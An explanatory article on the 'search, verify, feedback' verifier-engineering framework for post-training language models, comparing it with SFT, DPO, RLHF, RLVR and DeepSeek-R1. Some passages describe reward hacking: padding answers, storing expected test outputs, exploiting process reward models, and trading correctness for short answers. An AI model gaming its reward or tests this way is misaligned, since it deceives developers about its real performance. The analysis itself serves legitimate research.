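# Verifier engineering: the "search, verify, feedback" framework for post-training foundation models

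## What is verifier engineering, and who proposed it?

Verifier engineering is a framework for improving large AI models during post-training, the phase after initial training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. A model produces candidate answers, automated checkers called verifiers judge them, and developers use the judgements to retrain the model or to improve its output directly. Guan, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Search, Verify and Feedback* and presented this loop as the next paradigm of post-training. "Engineering" refers to choosing, building and combining verifiers, because in their view no single verifier can judge every kind of answer.

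### How developers train a foundation model

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Most of the models in this literature are language models, which read and write text in units called tokens (words or pieces of words). During pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but it is trained to continue text, not to answer questions. Given "What is 17 × 24?", it may well produce more multiplication questions, because exercise sheets list such questions one after another.

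Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. If x is a prompt and y a complete response, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy π answers x with y. All post-training methods change π to make good responses more likely. They differ mainly in where they get information about which responses are good.

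Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on finished examples. For example, someone writes out the working for 17 × 24 and the answer, 408, and training raises the probability of each token in that text. The model can learn only from responses that already exist, and SFT by itself gives it no examples of what to avoid.

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a perfect one, and a second family of methods starts from there. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, describe preference data as a query, several responses to it, and human preferences among those responses. The simplest unit is a preference pair, with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model is a separate neural network that learns from many such pairs to give any response a score, r(x, y). Its usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that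 a person prefers response A to response B at

σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the people. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. With π₀ for the model before this training, w for the chosen response and l for the rejected one, DPO minimises

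−log σ( β [ log π(w | x)/π₀(w | x) − log π(l | x)/π₀(l | x) ] ).

The expression falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the original model. The constant β controls how close the trained model stays to the original.

Guan and colleagues use "verifier" to mean anything that automatically judges a model's output. Some verifiers are programs, such as a line of code that compares the final answer with the correct one, a unit test, or a proof checker. Others are models, such as the reward model in RLHF or a language model prompted to act as a judge.

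Every verifier used for training carries a risk of reward hacking, in which the policy gains a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. The policy learns from the score, including any errors in it. For example, if a reward model scores long answers slightly too high, the policy gradually learns to pad its answers. Similarly, if the tests for a programming task try only three inputs, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass them all.

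### The authors

Eleven researchers posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 18 November 2024. Xinyan Guan, Yanjiang Liu and Xinyu Lu share first authorship, and Jie Lou, Bowen Yu, Yaojie Lu and Hongyu Lin are the corresponding authors. The other four are Boxi Cao, Ben He, Xianpei Han and Le Sun. The paper's listed institution is the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory at the Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences.

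Two of the four corresponding authors worked in industry. According to a footnote, Yu was on Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops the Qwen models, and Lou was at the social media company Xiaohongshu. The footnote also states that the four began the work at a personal meeting. The paper is therefore better read as the view of a group of researchers than as an account of how Alibaba trained Qwen, though Yu had first-hand knowledge of that training. Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) identifies Yu as Qwen's head of post-training and reports Yu's resignation on 4 March 2026. Later that month, KrASIA's *ByteDance hires former Qwen lead* carried a report that Yu had moved to ByteDance's Seed team, again to oversee post-training. Lou also worked with the laboratory on other papers. The computer science bibliography dblp lists several on its page *Hongyu Lin*, including one at ICLR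 2025 on how to evaluate reward models.

### From features to data to verifiers

Guan and colleagues support the proposal with a short history of machine learning in which models and supervision signals have grown together. A supervision signal is any information a model receives in training about what it should have produced, and a more powerful model needs more of this information to use its capacity.

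They call the first period feature engineering. Early methods such as support vector machines had little capacity, so experts chose which properties of the input to give them, such as the counts of certain words for a spam filter. Deep learning removed much of this work because neural networks learn useful features themselves. These networks needed correctly labelled examples, so effort moved to collecting them. This second period is called data engineering, and its best-known product is ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. In the paper's account, foundation models begin a third period, in which effort should move to building verifiers. In a table comparing the periods, the paper rates verifier engineering "high" for both generalisation (how well the gains carry over to new tasks) and scalability.

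Improving strong language models with more human annotation is difficult for two reasons. The first is cost. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a cat, but annotation that would still improve a strong model takes a lot of labour and often an expert's knowledge. The second is that people have trouble guiding a model that matches or surpasses them. They may be unable to write a better answer than the model's, or to notice what is wrong with it.

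The cost argument holds wherever an automatic check is cheaper than a person, which covers a wide range of tasks. The difficulty of guiding models that surpass people favours verifiers that don't rely on human judgement of each answer, but the framework also includes many that do. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a proof that no human could have found, because it tests each step against formal rules. A reward model, however, learns from human comparisons, so its training data includes errors where people could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

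The periods are also less distinct than a table makes them look. The first verifier Guan and colleagues list is the "golden annotation", a known correct answer for checking a response, which people have often supplied. They also classify reward models as needing extra training, usually on human preference data. A rule-based verifier, written by hand by someone who knows the task, has much in common with feature engineering. The third period differs in how it uses human contributions. An annotated example in SFT trains the model on one response, while a reference answer can be used to check any number of attempts at the same problem, and a reward model can score responses that no annotator saw.

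### What the group had already written

Cao and colleagues had already made both complaints about human annotation in their June 2024 survey of automated alignment, before the verifier engineering paper appeared in November. Eight of the survey's thirteen authors also co-wrote the later paper. "Alignment" usually means making a model behave as people intend, but the survey uses the word more loosely, and a footnote explains that its scope is in effect the whole post-training process. Much of what the survey calls automated alignment therefore reappears in the verifier engineering paper as post-training.

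According to the survey, written responses and preference data both require careful, expensive human work, and this expense grows with scale. Several studies had also found that language models already produced better data, in many respects, than ordinary annotators did. Developers must therefore hire increasingly expert annotators, while each annotation improves the model less. In the survey's account, people also judge responses less reliably as models pass human ability, and the preferences they record stop reflecting what they need.

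Cao and colleagues sorted the alternatives by the source of the alignment signal:

- Inductive bias means assumptions that let a model improve without any outside signal. One example is to sample many solutions to a mathematics problem and keep the most frequent answer, on the assumption that agreement between separate attempts indicates correctness.
- In behaviour imitation, one model learns from the outputs of another. Usually a strong model teaches a weaker one, but the survey also covers attempts to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one.
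- Model feedback comes from another model that judges the responses, with a numerical score, a right-or-wrong verdict or a written critique.
- Environment feedback comes from outside any trained judge, for example from software tools, social interaction, public opinion or a physical setting in which a robot acts.

Verifiers have a small place in this scheme, appearing under model feedback as the source of right-or-wrong verdicts in mathematical reasoning. The survey distinguishes outcome verifiers, which estimate whether the final result is correct, from process verifiers, which also assess the intermediate steps. In November, *Search, Verify and Feedback* used the word much more broadly, to include reward models, language-model judges, code interpreters, search engines and knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), whether the survey would have put them under model feedback or environment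 feedback.

The new paper also shifts the focus from where a signal might come from to what a developer can do with it. It arranges the same material, and a good deal more, into three successive steps: searching for candidate responses, verifying them, and giving feedback to the model. SFT, DPO and RLHF become different settings of a single loop, alongside techniques that leave the model's parameters unchanged and use a verifier only while the model is answering. The survey had come close to including these techniques when it described its inductive biases as ways to turn computation at answering time into alignment, but it had not built its scheme around that idea.

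The survey was also more explicit that automated alignment minimises human intervention without removing it, and that human oversight remains crucial to keep systems within ethical boundaries.

### A position paper with a literature review

*Search, Verify and Feedback* reports no experiments. It does not compare a model trained with the full loop to one trained in the ordinary way, and it does not measure generalisation or scalability, so the "high" ratings are assertions. Later passages describe generalising from a limited set of queries to new ones as a significant challenge, warn that a model may apply a capability in situations that do not suit it, and call deploying and scheduling many verifiers at once a challenging problem. These more cautious passages are hard to reconcile with a plain "high" in both rows of the table.

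The support for the framework comes from a long table that sorts more than thirty existing methods by how each one searches, verifies and feeds back. At least six of them came from members of the same group. The table is good evidence that methods developed separately for mathematics, coding, factual accuracy and general helpfulness can be broken down into these three parts. It cannot show that starting from the framework would help a developer build a better model, since most of these methods were invented before the framework had a name. The abstract closes with the claim that verifier engineering is "a fundamental pathway toward achieving Artificial General Intelligence", which it introduces with the words "We believe".

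The paper seems to have stayed a preprint. In February 2025 its arXiv record showed only the version of 18 November. In the README of its code repository for *Search, Verify and Feedback*, the group promised regular updates to the paper and the reading list, and in June 2025 the README still gave the arXiv preprint as the citation. By then the reading list had grown to include a row on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verification function replaces the reward model, according to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Neither dblp's list of Lin's 2025 publications nor the ACL Anthology's author page for Xinyu Lu, as of September 2026, includes a journal or conference version, although both include other papers by the group at major conferences.

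Members of the laboratory later built software for parts of the loop. AutoAlign (listed for ACL 2025 on the same Anthology page) is a toolkit that constructs alignment signals automatically and trains models on them over repeated rounds. Its abstract uses the survey's term "automated alignment". ScaleBox (listed for ACL 2026 on the Anthology page *Pengbo Wang*) runs model-written code against test cases at large scale to provide verifiable feedback for reinforcement learning and evaluation.

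## How do the search, verify and feedback stages work?

*Search, Verify and Feedback* describes the three stages using a goal-conditioned Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process formally describes a task in which an agent makes a series of choices, each leading to a new situation and perhaps a reward. Ordinarily the agent's policy depends only on the situation. In the goal-conditioned version, the agent must also act according to different goals (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

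### The formal model

Guan and colleagues build the model from six parts, which the question "What is 17 × 24?" can illustrate:

- A state s is what the model has to go on at one moment, mainly the prompt and the tokens it has written so far.
- An action a is the choice of the next token.
- The transition function T determines the next state. For a language model this involves no chance, because the chosen token simply joins the end of the text.
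- A goal g is a capability, such as mathematics, coding or writing. Here it is mathematics.
- The goal distribution p_g sets how often each goal comes up.
- The reward R_g(s, a) is the verifier's result for that goal, for example one point for ending with 408.

The aim is to find the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R_g(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E is an average over goals drawn from p_g and over the texts the policy writes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. If the only reward is one point for a correct final answer and γ is 1, J is the share of answers that are correct. If γ is 0.99, a correct answer is worth 0.37 points after 100 tokens and 0.13 after 200, so the objective favours short answers even if nobody intended that.

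The six parts don't fully determine J. The standard definition in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists the discount factor γ and a distribution over starting states, which for a language model are prompts. Guan and colleagues use γ in their formula without listing it, and they have no distribution over prompts. J therefore has no definite value until someone chooses a set of prompts. "Mathematics", for example, covers both school sums and olympiad problems, and a policy can do well on one and badly on the other.

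A second formula splits the reward for a goal into several sub-rewards:

R_g(s, a) = F( R_g,1(s, a), …, R_g,n(s, a) ).

Each sub-reward comes from one check, and the function F combines them. Guan and colleagues add that several weak verifiers can together give a reliable result, but they don't specify F.

In this model, search chooses the actions, verification computes the reward, and feedback changes the policy to increase J.

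### Search

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰ different texts of 20 tokens, so no search can try them all. The simplest way to explore them is linear search, in which the model writes one token after another until it finishes. This is cheap, but a bad early choice is hard to repair. Sampling several complete answers separately still counts as linear search. Suppose a model answers the question four times:

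- Answer A: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the total is 408.
- Answer B: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the total is 398.
- Answer C: 10 × 24 = 240 and 7 × 24 = 148, so the total is 388, with a long explanation of the method.
- Answer D: 17 × 25 − 17 = 408, followed by a long check that adds up 17 twenty-four times.

In tree search, the model tries several continuations at each step, and a verifier helps decide which to develop. The search could drop answer B at "17 × 4 = 58" and go back to "17 × 20 = 340". One common form, beam search, keeps a fixed number of the best partial answers. If it keeps four and tries six continuations of each, the model must write 24 candidate steps for every step it advances. Tree search can require far more text than this. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) estimates that one form, which judges partial solutions by completing them and checking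 the final answers, can use up to 20 million tokens for a single training example.

Guan and colleagues expect the extra computation in tree search to give a much better chance of finding the best answer. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested this idea in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Their verifier was a process reward model (PRM), which scores each reasoning step. They compared tree search with best-of-N, a simpler method that samples N complete answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Best-of-N averaged 72.7% accuracy with eight samples. The best beam search reached 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search, which plays partial answers out to the end and uses the resulting scores to decide where to search next, reached 71.2%. Neither difference from best-of-N was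 statistically significant, although the tree searches generated considerably more tokens.

At least one of the model's eight samples was correct 79.8% of the time, but the PRM failed to pick it out. The PRM's scores were less reliable for unfinished solutions, with a correlation with correctness of about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one model with one PRM, so a verifier that scores partial solutions more accurately could still make tree search worthwhile.

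Developers can also widen a search without changing its structure, for example by adjusting the sampling parameters. The sampler divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 become 67% and 33% at temperature 2, and 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5. A higher temperature gives more varied answers but also more incoherent ones. Top-k and top-p sampling instead exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

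The other way is to change the starting state, usually by changing the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps, which changes which continuations are likely from the first token. Program of Thoughts has it write a program instead, so that an interpreter does the calculations.

### Verify

Guan and colleagues classify verifiers along four dimensions. The first is the form of the result, which may be binary (right or wrong), a score, a ranking of several answers, or text such as a written critique. They present these forms in order of increasing information, but scores arguably carry more information than a ranking, because they show how far apart the answers are as well as their order.

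The second dimension is granularity, the amount of text a verifier judges at once. For answer B, a verifier that judges whole answers returns only "wrong". A step-level verifier accepts 17 × 20 = 340 and rejects 17 × 4 = 58, and a token-level verifier could mark the digit 5 as wrong. Guan and colleagues prefer finer checks for training, which reduce the risk that a model learns shortcuts.

The remaining dimensions are whether the judgement comes from a program or a model, and whether the verifier needs extra training. Programs give consistent, interpretable results but handle variety badly. For instance, a keyword filter misses a paraphrased insult. Model-based verifiers handle variety better but are less certain. Guan and colleagues expect specially trained verifiers to be more accurate in their own domain, and ready-made ones to be less sensitive to a change of domain.

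The table gives the paper's classification of nine verifier types. An outcome reward model scores a finished answer. "Reference answer" replaces the paper's term "golden annotation".

| Verifier | Form of result | Granularity | Source | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Binary, text | Step, whole answer | Program | No |
| Rule-based | Binary, text | Step, whole answer | Program | No |
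| Code interpreter | Binary, score, text | Token, step, whole answer | Program | No |
| Outcome reward model | Binary, score, ranking, text | Whole answer | Model | Yes |
| Language model | Binary, score, ranking, text | Step, whole answer | Model | Yes |
| Tool | Binary, score, ranking, text | Token, step, whole answer | Program | No |
| Search engine | Text | Step, whole answer | Program | No |
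| Process reward model | Score | Token, step | Model | Yes |
| Knowledge graph | Text | Step, whole answer | Program | No |

The last two columns of the table contain the same information, since every program-based verifier is marked "No" and every model-based verifier is marked "Yes". As filled in, the table therefore has only three distinct dimensions.

### Feedback

If the verifier checks only the final number, answers A, B, C and D score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Training-based feedback changes the model's parameters, so later questions can benefit. Inference-based feedback leaves the parameters alone and changes how the model produces its answer.

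Imitation learning fine-tunes the model on the answers that passed, so it would train on A and D and discard B and C. STaR, one of the methods Guan and colleagues list, does this with worked solutions that end in the correct answer.

Preference learning needs pairs of a better and a worse answer. The four scores give four pairs: A over B, A over C, D over B and D over C. A and D have equal scores, as do B and C, so neither combination forms a pair. In Self-Rewarding, a listed example, the model judges its own answers to build the pairs, trains on them with DPO, and repeats the process.

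Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly. RLTF, for example, rewards a coding model according to the results of running its programs. The calculation is easiest to follow in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) gives its formula as

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is the score of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Here both are 0.5, so the four answers get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so the correct first step in B gets the same −1 as the mistake after it. A begins with the same step and gets +1, which roughly cancels this out.

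If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) also describes this weakness. Four correct answers could still be used for imitation learning, but they would provide no pairs for preference learning.

In verifier-guided feedback, a verifier selects among the model's outputs, but its judgment is not fed back to the model. The system would return A or D to the user. Tree of Thoughts applies this method to individual steps, using a language model to choose which branches to continue. Users don't have a reference answer to the question they are asking, so the scores have to come from a verifier that doesn't need one, such as a calculator or a reward model.

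In verifier-aware feedback, the model reads the verifier's result and tries again. CRITIC, for example, lets a model revise its solution using feedback from calculators and code interpreters. Given answer B and the note "17 × 4 is 68, not 58", the model can correct the arithmetic, whereas a score of 0 would show only that something was wrong.

The quality of a verifier's written feedback matters as well as the accuracy of its verdict. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an example in which a model answered 54 to a counting problem whose answer is 48. A verifier without special training correctly marked the solution as wrong but endorsed its logic in the explanation. That explanation would not have affected a system that used only the verdict, but a model that read it could have kept its mistake.

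Text also fits awkwardly into the formal model, because J adds up numbers and a critique is not a number. Guan and colleagues handle this by letting feedback change either the policy's parameters or the state. A critique changes the state by adding text for the model to read. If all four answers had been wrong, critique would be the only one of the five methods with a way to reach 408, because the others would have no correct answer to select or learn from.

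### Averaging or multiplying two scores

Suppose the developer also wants short answers and adds a check that gives one point for staying within a length limit. A and B pass, while C and D fail. F now has to combine two scores, and how it combines them changes what the model learns. The GRPO advantages are in brackets.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 (+1.41) | 1 (+1.73) |
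| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |

With the average, a short wrong answer earns the same reward as a long correct one. If a model can shorten its answers more easily than it can get the arithmetic right, it can gain reward by writing short wrong answers. The product prevents this, but it gives the long correct answer D the same reward as the two wrong ones, so training makes D less likely. On a hard problem where every correct answer is long, all the products are zero and the model learns nothing.

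In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a real version of this example at NVIDIA, with competition-level problems and a limit of 4,000 tokens. They added the two scores, which gives the same advantages as averaging because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO reduced the share of its answers over the limit on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 85.6% to 2.1%, but its accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 50.2%. Reducing the weight of the length score to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers exceeded the limit.

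A third rule worked better. It gave the correctness point as before, but gave the length point only if the answer was also correct. In the arithmetic example, A, B, C and D would score 2, 0, 0 and 1, so D ranks below A but above both wrong answers. Correctness fell only slightly early on. AIME accuracy under GRPO rose to 53.3%, though 29.2% of answers now exceeded the limit.

Liu and colleagues also changed when the scores are combined. In a group of two answers, GRPO gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 1 as for totals of 0 and 2, although the second gap is larger. Their method, GDPO, compares the answers on each score separately and then adds the results. Together with the third rule, it raised AIME accuracy to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. The formal model's F combines the sub-rewards of a single answer, so it can't describe GDPO, which first compares each sub-reward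 across the group. GDPO moves part of the combining from the verify stage to the feedback stage.

### Problems with the classification

Some entries in the table of verifiers conflict with the rest of *Search, Verify and Feedback*. The table classes reference answers as program-based, though Guan and colleagues elsewhere describe them as manually annotated. A program does only the comparison, using a rule to decide, for example, whether "408.0" matches "408". The same confusion appears in the paper's account of STaR, whose check needs both an answer and a rule. The text describes STaR's verifier as rule-based, while the table of methods lists a golden annotation. The label "program-based" also obscures the human work behind the answers, which none of the four dimensions records.

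The "Yes" for extra training in the table's language-model row is too simple. Guan and colleagues write that verifiers without extra training often rely on existing models, and cite *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) as an example. In that paper, GPT-4 judged chatbot answers from a prompt alone and agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *JudgeBench* (2024) separates prompted judges from fine-tuned ones, and the row should allow for both. This would also make the table's last two columns differ.

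Some judges belong in two rows of the table, such as a language model that is given a reference solution. In a small test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

The most serious error Guan and colleagues make is to describe OmegaPRM as an inference-based technique that uses a process reward model to search for the highest-scoring answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a way to collect training data for such a model, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes it the same way.

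OmegaPRM looks for the first mistake in a solution. It cuts the solution in half, has a language model complete the solution from the first half eight times, and compares the final answers with the reference answer. If at least one matches, the method treats the first half as sound and searches the second. Otherwise it searches the first. It then halves that part and repeats the process. For a solution in 16 pieces, this takes four rounds and 32 completions, compared with 128 to test every piece. The method stores the completions in a tree and reuses them to find more mistakes. No process reward model guides this search, because none has been trained yet at this stage.

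Luo and colleagues then trained their PRM on 1.5 million of the resulting step labels. They sampled 64 answers separately, which is linear search, and used the PRM to weight a vote among them. This raised the success rate of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 competition problems from 51% to 69.4%. An ordinary majority vote reached 67.2%, so the PRM added only 2.2 percentage points.

The framework can describe this work as two loops, one that builds a verifier and one that uses it. But the first loop doesn't fit the definition of feedback, because its results train the verifier rather than the policy. The paper's table of methods omits OmegaPRM, although the text and the main diagram use it as an example.

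Smaller inconsistencies affect all three stages. Guan and colleagues list beam search both as a tree structure and as a way to adjust sampling parameters. In the text, they describe a process reward model by Lightman and colleagues as guiding a tree search, but in the table they list the search as linear. They classify their own method KGR, which corrects answers with a knowledge graph, as verifier-aware in the text but verifier-guided in the table. The later README for *Search, Verify and Feedback* adds labels from outside the nine types. Its row for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has "Binary Verifier", although "binary" describes the form of a verifier's result, and another row has "Human", which is not an automated verifier.

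Later papers sort verifiers differently. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) makes training method a main category and describes it in more detail than a yes or no. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) starts from the task. Its method tags each written criterion for a good result with what a verifier must do to check it, then merges the tags into a small set of capabilities. These capabilities don't depend on whether a program or a model does the checking. This is a more useful starting point for a developer choosing a verifier than the table of nine types, which describes the available verifiers but not how to match them to a task.

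## How does it relate to RLHF and RLVR?

RLHF and RLVR are both instances of the search, verify and feedback loop. The verifier is a reward model in RLHF and a correctness check in RLVR. Guan and colleagues analysed RLHF, SFT and DPO in these terms. Later in the month their paper appeared, a different group named RLVR, which soon became much better known than verifier engineering.

### SFT, DPO and RLHF as one loop

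All three methods use linear search in this analysis. They differ in how many paths they use and where the verdicts come from.

| Method | Search | Verify | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One path, fixed by the training data | Every token on the path is right, every other token wrong | Imitation learning |
| DPO | Two paths, fixed by a preference pair | The chosen path is right, the rejected path wrong | Preference learning |
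| RLHF | Paths sampled from the policy | A reward model scores them | Reinforcement learning with PPO |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a model more likely to produce responses that score better than expected, while limiting how much each update changes the model.

The SFT row uses the words "search" and "verify" loosely. The model doesn't explore, because someone else has already written the response, and nothing checks that response during training. But the row does show how strict SFT is. If the training example for 17 × 24 contains "so the total is 408", SFT makes "therefore" less likely in the position of "so", although "therefore" would be just as good. A verifier that checked only the final number would accept either word.

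Guan and colleagues are inconsistent about which part of RLHF is the verifier. Their overview names the reward model, as in the table above, but their later discussion has a value function scoring each state. These are different networks: a reward model scores a finished response, while a value function predicts the score an unfinished response will eventually get. PPO uses the prediction as a baseline, so a response that scores 1 when the value function predicted 0.5 becomes more likely. The value function learns from the reward model's scores and adds no separate judgement of quality.

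The framework doesn't change how a developer would run SFT, DPO or RLHF, so it may only rename them. The best argument that it does more is that a common vocabulary shows which combinations are untried. For example, replacing the imitation learning in STaR with reinforcement learning gives RLVR for mathematics. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLVR and described it as a simplified form of earlier methods, including STaR.

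But Guan and colleagues did not single out this combination. Their suggestions for future work included search algorithms that estimate how far a partial answer is from the goal, and a system that sends each instruction to suitable verifiers. The combination wasn't new either, since Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that had used it for mathematics. A combination missing from Guan and colleagues' table of methods may also have been tried already. No row combines a process reward model with reinforcement learning, yet they credit Math-Shepherd with rewarding a model step by step in this way. Even when a combination is untried, the framework gives no reason to expect that it would work.

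### Where human judgement remains

*Search, Verify and Feedback* contrasts verifier engineering with RLHF in its introduction, describing RLHF as relying on a limited set of verifiers and feedback methods, but it also includes RLHF in its table of methods. These are consistent if verifier engineering is a general scheme plus a recommendation to use many verifiers. RLHF is then the special case with a single verifier, where the function F has nothing to combine. A developer can follow the recommendation by adding unit tests to an RLHF system, without switching to a rival method.

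Automated verifiers move most human work out of the loop but don't eliminate it. People still supply many of the reference answers and the comparisons used to train most reward models, and they may have to keep supplying comparisons. Guan and colleagues note that the developers of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, periodically collected new labels because a fixed reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes.

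The definition of the verify stage allows "selective manual annotation", which fits poorly with a framework built on automated verifiers. It could still be practical if, for instance, people judged only the responses on which the verifiers disagree.

### RLVR in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers applied SFT, then DPO, and finally RLVR. The RLVR objective is almost the same as the usual one for RLHF, with a check v(x, y) in place of the reward model's score:

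maximise E[ v(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) ], where v = 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from π₀, the model at the start of this stage. For a single response, the penalty is β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). The final 8-billion-parameter model was trained with β = 0.05. If training has made a correct response 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35, and the response still earns 9.65 points. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from losing its other abilities as it learns to pass the check.

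Lambert and colleagues used about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems from GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level). For these, a program extracted the model's final answer and compared it with the reference answer. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a short program could test, such as a required number of paragraphs. IFEval is a benchmark for following such instructions.

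The table shows scores before and after RLVR. The averages cover other benchmarks too, and the selection for the 405B model was slightly different.

| Benchmark | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |
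| Average | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

Most of these gains are small. The largest, on MATH for the 405B model, partly makes up for an earlier drop from 63.4 to 59.9 caused by DPO. Lambert and colleagues saved the 8B model at intervals and kept the version that did best on MATH and IFEval, which probably slightly overstates its gains on those two benchmarks.

In another experiment, they added a reward model's score to the result of the check. The check alone gave better GSM8K scores, and the added score seemed to introduce noise. This counts against the idea that several verifiers are better than one, but the test was narrow, since it used one mathematics dataset and combined the scores by simple addition. The reward model was still useful for initializing the value function, which supplies baselines, and training worked best when the value function started as a copy of a general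 reward model. Guan and colleagues do not separate supplying baselines from scoring outputs when they describe the value function as the scorer in RLHF.

The original table of methods in *Search, Verify and Feedback* does not include RLVR, but it does include RLTF and a similar method, PPOCoder. Both learn from the results of running code. Lambert and colleagues call RLVR a simpler form of this approach, and they used it as one stage in training a general-purpose model, with checks for more than one skill. Guan and colleagues later added a row for RLVR to the README for *Search, Verify and Feedback*, listing it as linear search, a binary verifier and reinforcement learning, with "General" as its task.

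### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that rewards from simple checks could produce much larger gains. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The developers trained the first, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model, without SFT. Its reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. The developers used rules to check mathematical answers and test cases to check programs.

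For each question, the model wrote 16 answers for GRPO to compare. GRPO uses the group's average score in place of PPO's value function, which is usually about as large as the policy and so takes a lot of computing resources to train. DeepSeek's researchers also say that a value function has trouble with long reasoning, because the model may later correct an early mistake that makes the answer look likely to fail. In their test on mathematics problems, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage there was that it needed fewer resources.

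R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote among its answers reached 86.7%.

DeepSeek achieved this with linear search and a verdict on the final answer. Guan and colleagues had favoured tree search for complex reasoning and finer-grained verification for training. DeepSeek's researchers tried both and listed them as unsuccessful attempts. They gave three reasons for giving up on process reward models:

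- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and manual labelling doesn't scale.
- The policy learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model adds cost and complexity.

They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, both to find answers and to produce training data. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, so they limited how many the search could try at each point. That limit could leave the model stuck with a mediocre solution. The search also depended on a value model to guide every step, and they struggled to train one accurate enough to keep improving the policy.

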